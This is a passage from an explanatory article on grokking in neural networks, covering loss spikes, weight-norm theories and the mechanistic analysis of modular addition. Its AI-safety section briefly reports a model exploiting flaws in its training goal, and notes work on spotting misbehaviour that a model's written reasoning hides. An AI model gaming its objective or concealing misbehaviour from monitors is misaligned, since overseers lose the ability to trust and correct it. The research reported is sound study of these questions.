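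Eventually the growth pushes the correct logit's lead below the threshold on some training examples, and their missing gradients return. The team estimated how Adam responds when recent gradients were about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and one of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ appears. With Adam's averaging rates set to 0.9 and 0.95, m rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and √v to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. At a learning rate of 0.001, the step is about 4 × 10⁻⁴. In actual runs, typical steps were about 10⁻⁵ before a spike, and many reached 4 × 10⁻⁴ during it. Changing so many weights by so much at once made the network's answers almost random.

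Their interventions support this account. Computing the loss in float64 removed the spikes, even with everything else in float32. So did subtracting the average from the logit gradients, which makes them add up to zero again. Once the loss had reached exactly zero, the team also tried switching from Adam to gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. A spike came at about the same time as with Adam, but the network never recovered. Adam's rescaling is therefore not essential to a spike, though it supplies the large steps and then shrinks them again so that training can continue.

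This explains the spikes better than it explains grokking. On modular division, Hanqing Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy rise in steps, one with each spike, until it reached 100% after 500,000 updates. They suggested that the spikes help the network leave poor solutions, but the match between spikes and steps is only a correlation.

In October 2026, Barron and colleagues of Google DeepMind tested how the spikes affect accuracy. They eliminated the spikes by rewriting the loss so that the program never adds the small term to 1 before computing the correct answer's gradient. On addition modulo 31, with weight decay, average test accuracy was 100% with the corrected loss and 94% with the standard one. On a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, the two versions performed alike up to 61% test accuracy. Then a spike cut the standard version's accuracy to 23%, while the corrected version's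 rose to 85%. The spikes reduced accuracy in these tasks, both with and without weight decay.

The spikes may still help in networks like those of Thilak and colleagues, which use LayerNorm but no weight decay. LayerNorm rescales signals to a standard size. If it comes just before the output, enlarging the weights before it does not change the logits, but a step of a given size turns larger weights by a smaller angle. Barron and colleagues argue that each spike therefore acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate, but they did not test this experimentally.

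Their analysis also explains why the default ε causes trouble. With weight decay, the correct logit's lead stops growing at about ln(1/ε). This limit is 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸, just above the threshold of 16.6, and 16.1 for ε = 10⁻⁷, just below it. Without weight decay the lead keeps growing, which fits the spikes that Thilak and colleagues also saw at ε = 10⁻⁷.

### Does the norm have to fall?

The StableMax experiments also challenge Omnigrok. Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked while their weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require the norm to fall, and the formula for the wait cannot apply to these runs.

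The objection is weaker against the idea that some norms favour generalization, because a norm that is too large for softmax may suit StableMax. StableMax needs far larger logits to reach a low loss. In Barron and colleagues' tests, the correct logit ended up ahead by about 3,200 with StableMax and by 18 with the corrected softmax.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the role of the norm more directly. They first trained small networks normally on modular addition. For a given modulus and weight decay, the networks generalized at nearly the same norm whatever fraction of the data they trained on, which looks like the threshold in Omnigrok. Then they held the norm at fixed multiples of this value, from 0.85 to 1.15, throughout training. The networks grokked at every multiple, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm. By their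 fit, raising the norm by a tenth of its value at generalization in normal training roughly doubles the delay (e⁰·⁷⁵ ≈ 2.1).

So in these networks the weight norm controls how fast generalization comes, but it doesn't have to reach a threshold first. Rescaling the weights once, after memorization, changed the time to grok by at most about 15%, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. LayerNorm altered the effect, as expected if the size of the weights matters only when it affects the size of the outputs. This may be why other researchers, using different networks and tasks, found that the norm predicts little.

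### Successors and exact results

Two accounts from 2023 tried to explain why a network leaves a solution that already fits the training data. Vikrant Varma and colleagues compared the efficiency of "circuits", parts of a network that each carry out a particular computation. A circuit that generalizes can produce the same logits as one that memorizes, but with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually favours it. Only the memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the training set grows, which would explain why more data helps. This account helps explain why Omnigrok linked small weights to generalization, but it still relies on weight decay.

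Tanishq Kumar and colleagues explained grokking as a transition from "lazy" to feature learning. The network first fits the training data while its features stay close to their random starting point, and learns useful features only later. On this view, large initial weights delay generalization because they let a network fit the data without changing its features much. Kumar and colleagues obtained grokking without regularization, though in shallow networks trained with squared error. Prieto and colleagues objected that the account does not explain why these tasks make networks lazy.

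*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derived upper and lower bounds on the delay under weight decay. Up to constant factors, the delay equals the logarithm of the ratio of the squared weight norm after memorization to that after generalization, divided by the rate at which training shrinks the weights. This has the same form as the Omnigrok formula. In 293 runs, the delay scaled roughly as predicted, but forecasts for individual runs were off by 35% on average.

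How fast the weights shrink is less certain. Truong, Truong and colleagues assume that AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, shrinks weights at least as fast as plain gradient descent. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports only about a quarter of that speed. One plausible reason is that Adam enlarges small gradients, so the loss may still affect the weights when the Omnigrok derivation treats its effect as zero.

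In linear models, the delay can be calculated exactly. Take a model that predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and suppose that x₂ is zero in every training example and irrelevant to the true answer. The training loss never changes θ₂, so its random starting value spoils predictions on new examples with a nonzero x₂. Only weight decay can remove it. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, proved a general version of this for gradient descent with momentum β. The number of steps is about

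(1 − β)/(ηλ) · ln(initial error/final error),

where the errors are the distances of such weights from their final values. With β = 0.9 and ηλ = 0.001, reducing the error by a factor of e takes about 100 steps. The delay on modular addition also scaled in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ). But Kim's theory does not cover grokking without weight decay, the learning of new features, or the sudden jump in accuracy.

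A linear model can also generalize late while its weights grow. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) studied a model that sorts points into two classes by the sign of w·x + b, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. They assumed that the best boundary has b = 0. Late in training, the points closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these points, they pull b away from zero and test accuracy can fall. Afterwards b stays bounded while the norm of w grows like ln t, so the boundary's offset, b/‖w‖, slowly shrinks. Halving the offset requires doubling ln t, for example from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000. A very long delay therefore needs neither weight decay nor an adaptive optimizer, although a linear model with fixed inputs has no embeddings to learn.

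## Why did grokking become a test case for interpretability?

Theories about weights and optimizers try to explain why a network leaves a solution that only fits its training data, but not what the network computes once it has generalized. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study that second question by examining a network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes along the way) to try to work out which algorithm it runs.

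Grokking suited interpretability research well. The networks were small enough for one person to study in detail. Modular addition has a known correct answer for every input, and with a modulus of 113 there are only 113² = 12,769 inputs, so a researcher can check a proposed algorithm on all of them. But researchers had not programmed a method of addition into the network, so there was still an algorithm to discover. Many people with no interest in interpretability also wanted to know why the delay happened.

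Tom Lieberum found that a single-layer transformer can grok, and that its activations vary periodically with the inputs. Neel Nanda, who had recently left Anthropic's interpretability team, then worked out the algorithm the model used. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) described it on the AI Alignment Forum on 15 August. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the ICLR paper developed from that post.

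### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 on a circle and adds two of them by adding their angles. The angle between neighbouring numbers is w = 2πk/p, where the frequency k is a whole number. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns x into cos(wx) and sin(wx), the coordinates of a point at the angle wx. It does the same for y.
2. The attention layer and the neurons after it combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle:
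   cos(w(x+y)) = cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy)
   sin(w(x+y)) = sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy)
3. For each possible answer z, the output layer multiplies the first of these coordinates by cos(wz) and the second by sin(wz), and adds the two products. By another trigonometric identity, the sum is cos(w(x+y−z)).

The result is 1 if z is the correct answer and smaller otherwise. The wrap-around needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

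Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Neighbouring numbers are 360°/7 ≈ 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°, the position of 2. In coordinates,

cos: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22
sin: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.97,

and the seven possible answers get these scores:

| z | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
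| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

Most of this is easy for a network. The embedding is a lookup table, and the scores are weighted sums in which cos(wz) and sin(wz) are fixed weights. The hard part is multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. The network does some of this in the attention layer and some with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. According to Nanda and Lieberum, for example, ReLU(0.5 + cos(wx) + cos(wy)) is roughly

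0.71 + 0.70 cos(wx) + 0.70 cos(wy) + 0.43 cos(wx)cos(wy),

which includes one of the products that the network needs.

A single frequency is enough for p = 7 but impractical for p = 113. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998. To turn that difference into a lead of 10 in the logits, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500, which takes large weights. Other frequencies have the same problem, because 113 is prime and changing k changes only which wrong answers come close. The network therefore adds up the scores for several frequencies. The table shows how this separates the answers, with equal weights for the five frequencies that Nanda found in the main network.

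| Distance of z from the correct answer | k = 1 | k = 14 | k = 35 | Sum for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer gets more than 2.59, so the correct one leads by about 2.4.

### Evidence from one network

The main network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs, using weight decay and the whole training set in every step. It fit the training data quickly and generalized after about 10,000 epochs.

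They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant in the embeddings, and only five in the later layers. Most neurons had also specialized in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula with sines and cosines of that frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation.

The algorithm also predicts a formula for the logits, Σ α_k cos(w_k(x+y−z)), where w_k is the angle for frequency k. With only the five weights α_k to fit, this formula explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's values lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

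The experiments in which the team removed frequencies are more convincing than the formula's fit, because a formula can fit well without describing what the network does. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the team deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

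This is unusually strong evidence for an account of how a neural network works, but Nanda and Lieberum could not explain why the embeddings contain a sixth frequency or how a group of neurons not tied to any frequency helps the network. Networks trained from other random starting weights used three or four different frequencies but the same method.

Later work showed that networks can combine the sines and cosines in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that simply add the two points on the circle, like the toy network in the parallelogram theory. The distance of this sum from the centre depends on x − y, so the score becomes

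|cos(w(x−y)/2)| · cos(w(x+y−z)).

If x and y are almost opposite each other on the circle, this frequency gives almost no information about the answer, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. Transformers whose attention always weights both inputs equally tended to learn this "pizza" method, while those with ordinary attention tended to learn the "clock" method that Nanda had found. So two networks with similar circles in their embeddings may calculate the answer differently.

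In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues proposed that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves remainder 2 modulo 5 and 3 modulo 7 is 17. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like 5 and 7, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. In the table above, k = 14 barely distinguishes the correct answer from one 8 places away, but k = 35 rules that one out. The clock and the pizza can therefore count as one algorithm or two, depending on how detailed the description is.

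### Progress before accuracy

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily during training and track an ability before it appears in the accuracy. To calculate the *restricted loss*, they kept only the five key frequencies and a constant in the logits and measured the network's loss. To calculate the *excluded loss*, they removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, which shows how well the network does by memorization alone.

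| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

These are stages of a single run, unlike the four learning phases by which Liu and colleagues had classified whole runs.

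During circuit formation, the excluded loss rises because the network comes to depend on the key frequencies even for examples it has already memorized. It still fails on new pairs because the remains of the memorized solution add large errors to the logits. When the team deleted everything except the key frequencies, the network did better on new pairs well before its ordinary test accuracy rose. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore happens because training removes the memorized solution after the general one has formed.

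The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both. The main network never grokked without some form of regularization. This can't be true of all networks, since Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay. But it fits Varma and colleagues' account, in which weight decay works against memorization because memorizing many examples takes large weights. With a modulus of 53, where there is much less to memorize, networks grokked only when the team raised the weight decay from 1 to 5. With a modulus of 401, where 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, networks generalized immediately.

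The measures depend on hindsight, which is a serious limitation. Computing the restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. The team also tried computing the excluded loss for every frequency and taking the largest value, which avoids this problem but still requires knowing the algorithm first. The team also could not predict when the jump would come.

### Does a network find the rule by chance?

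The progress measures made it possible to test an early guess about grokking. On 11 January 2022, five days after Power and colleagues posted their paper, *Grokking Grokking* (Millidge, 2022) suggested that networks find the rule by chance. A network with far more weights than it needs has a large connected region of weight settings with zero training loss. Training first reaches this region at a roughly random point, where the network probably generalizes badly. Noise in the gradients then moves the network around the region at random until, perhaps much later, it reaches a part where it generalizes. If good solutions tend to have small weights, weight decay would speed this up by keeping the weights small. Millidge called these ideas mostly speculative.

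The network's restricted loss fell for thousands of epochs before the network learned the rule. If the network had reached the rule by a random walk, that loss should have shown no steady trend beforehand. There was also no noise from random batches to drive such a walk, because every step used the whole training set.

Millidge's *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) acknowledged that the original post had not explained why a random walk should lead towards generalization and then stay there. It suggested that gradient noise pushes networks towards flat regions, which also take up more of the space. A walk with this drift could make steady progress, so the progress measures rule out only an undirected walk. But the drift still requires noise, which the main network's training lacked. In Musat's *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), the network also moves through the region of zero loss, but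 weight decay drives it instead of noise. Musat proved that, in the limit of tiny learning rates and weight decay, training after memorization moves through this region in a way that reduces the weight norm.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence against random search in a different task. The network receives n inputs, each +1 or −1, and must compute the product of k of them without being told which k. Identifying most of the k inputs doesn't improve accuracy, because the product of any other set is uncorrelated with the answer. Accuracy therefore stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly.

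A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million runs came close to doing so. How long a run took depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw. Widening the network would give a random search more chances at once, but beyond a certain width it stopped making runs faster.

The progress starts with a small difference between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant inputs. For example, a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 is active when its inputs contain more +1s than −1s. The gradient for input i depends on how strongly this activity correlates with the correct output multiplied by x_i. The correct output is the product of the k relevant inputs. If x_i is one of them, multiplying by it again cancels it, since x_i² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 inputs. If x_i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 inputs. The neuron's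 activity correlates more strongly with the shorter product, so relevant inputs get slightly larger gradients from the start, and training amplifies the difference.

Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorize. Barak and colleagues also saw grokking when they limited the number of examples and added weight decay. Their work shows that an abrupt rise in accuracy can follow steady hidden progress with or without memorization.

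### Sudden changes in larger models

Nanda and Lieberum called such an abrupt change a phase change, and proposed that grokking occurs when a model trains with limited data and regularization on a task that has one. Their best-known comparison was with induction heads, which are attention heads that help language models continue repeated text. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions.) If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the model has just read "Harry", an induction head looks up what followed "Harry" last time and predicts "Potter". It depends on another attention head, which records which word came before each word. Language models acquire this ability within a short stretch of training.

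The comparison has some experimental support. A small transformer trained on a constant supply of new five-digit addition problems improved in sudden steps, with no gap between training and test loss. It grokked when it was trained on only 700 problems. Results were similar on a task with repeated sequences, where grokking occurred with 512 examples.

Nanda and Lieberum acknowledged that their explanation was more speculative. If two parts of a circuit are useful only together, each gets a weak gradient while the other works poorly. As one improves, the gradient for the other grows, so progress accelerates. Memorization doesn't need this coordination, so it improves faster at first. They also speculated that the smooth loss curves of large models are the sum of many small phase changes.

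If a circuit's parts are useless on their own, it is unclear how the circuit gets started. Nanda favoured the idea that random initial weights already contain faint versions of useful parts, which training strengthens. Eric Michaud had found a sign of this in modular addition. When Michaud projected a network's initial embeddings onto the two main directions of its final embeddings, the numbers already formed a rough circle. This is weak evidence because the directions come from the finished network. Nanda also conceded that a useful pattern present at the start is hard to distinguish from one that forms in the first few hundred steps.

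A theory published in February 2026 by Jianliang He and colleagues supports Nanda's guess for two-layer networks trained on modular addition. They proved that each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, and that one grows until it dominates. Which frequency dominates depends on the frequencies' initial sizes and on how well their phases, the positions of their peaks, line up between the neuron's input and output weights.

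### Value for AI safety

Nanda and colleagues were interested in sudden changes partly because dangerous behaviour might appear suddenly too. They cited a case in which making a model just 30% larger led it to exploit flaws in the goal it was trained on. A measure that rose steadily beforehand could serve as a warning. Their measures can't do this for an unknown ability, because the researchers had to analyse the trained network before they could define the measures. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a tiny network that performs one task.

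Nanda has since said the work's main contribution was showing that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. The work also drew many people into the field. But Nanda thinks people often overrate it, and that the algorithm and the insights into grokking matter much less than the demonstration. When a reader called the original post some of the most significant alignment work in years, Nanda disagreed.

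Since then, two leading teams have moved away from the kind of complete explanation that worked here. In December 2025, Nanda's group at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more direct work on safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as inspecting a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that its written reasoning doesn't reveal. Fully explaining a large model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring.

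Some researchers remain hopeful about reading networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Even if this is right, knowing what most neurons respond to is less than Nanda and colleagues achieved for modular addition, where they could replace the network's output with a short formula and get better answers.
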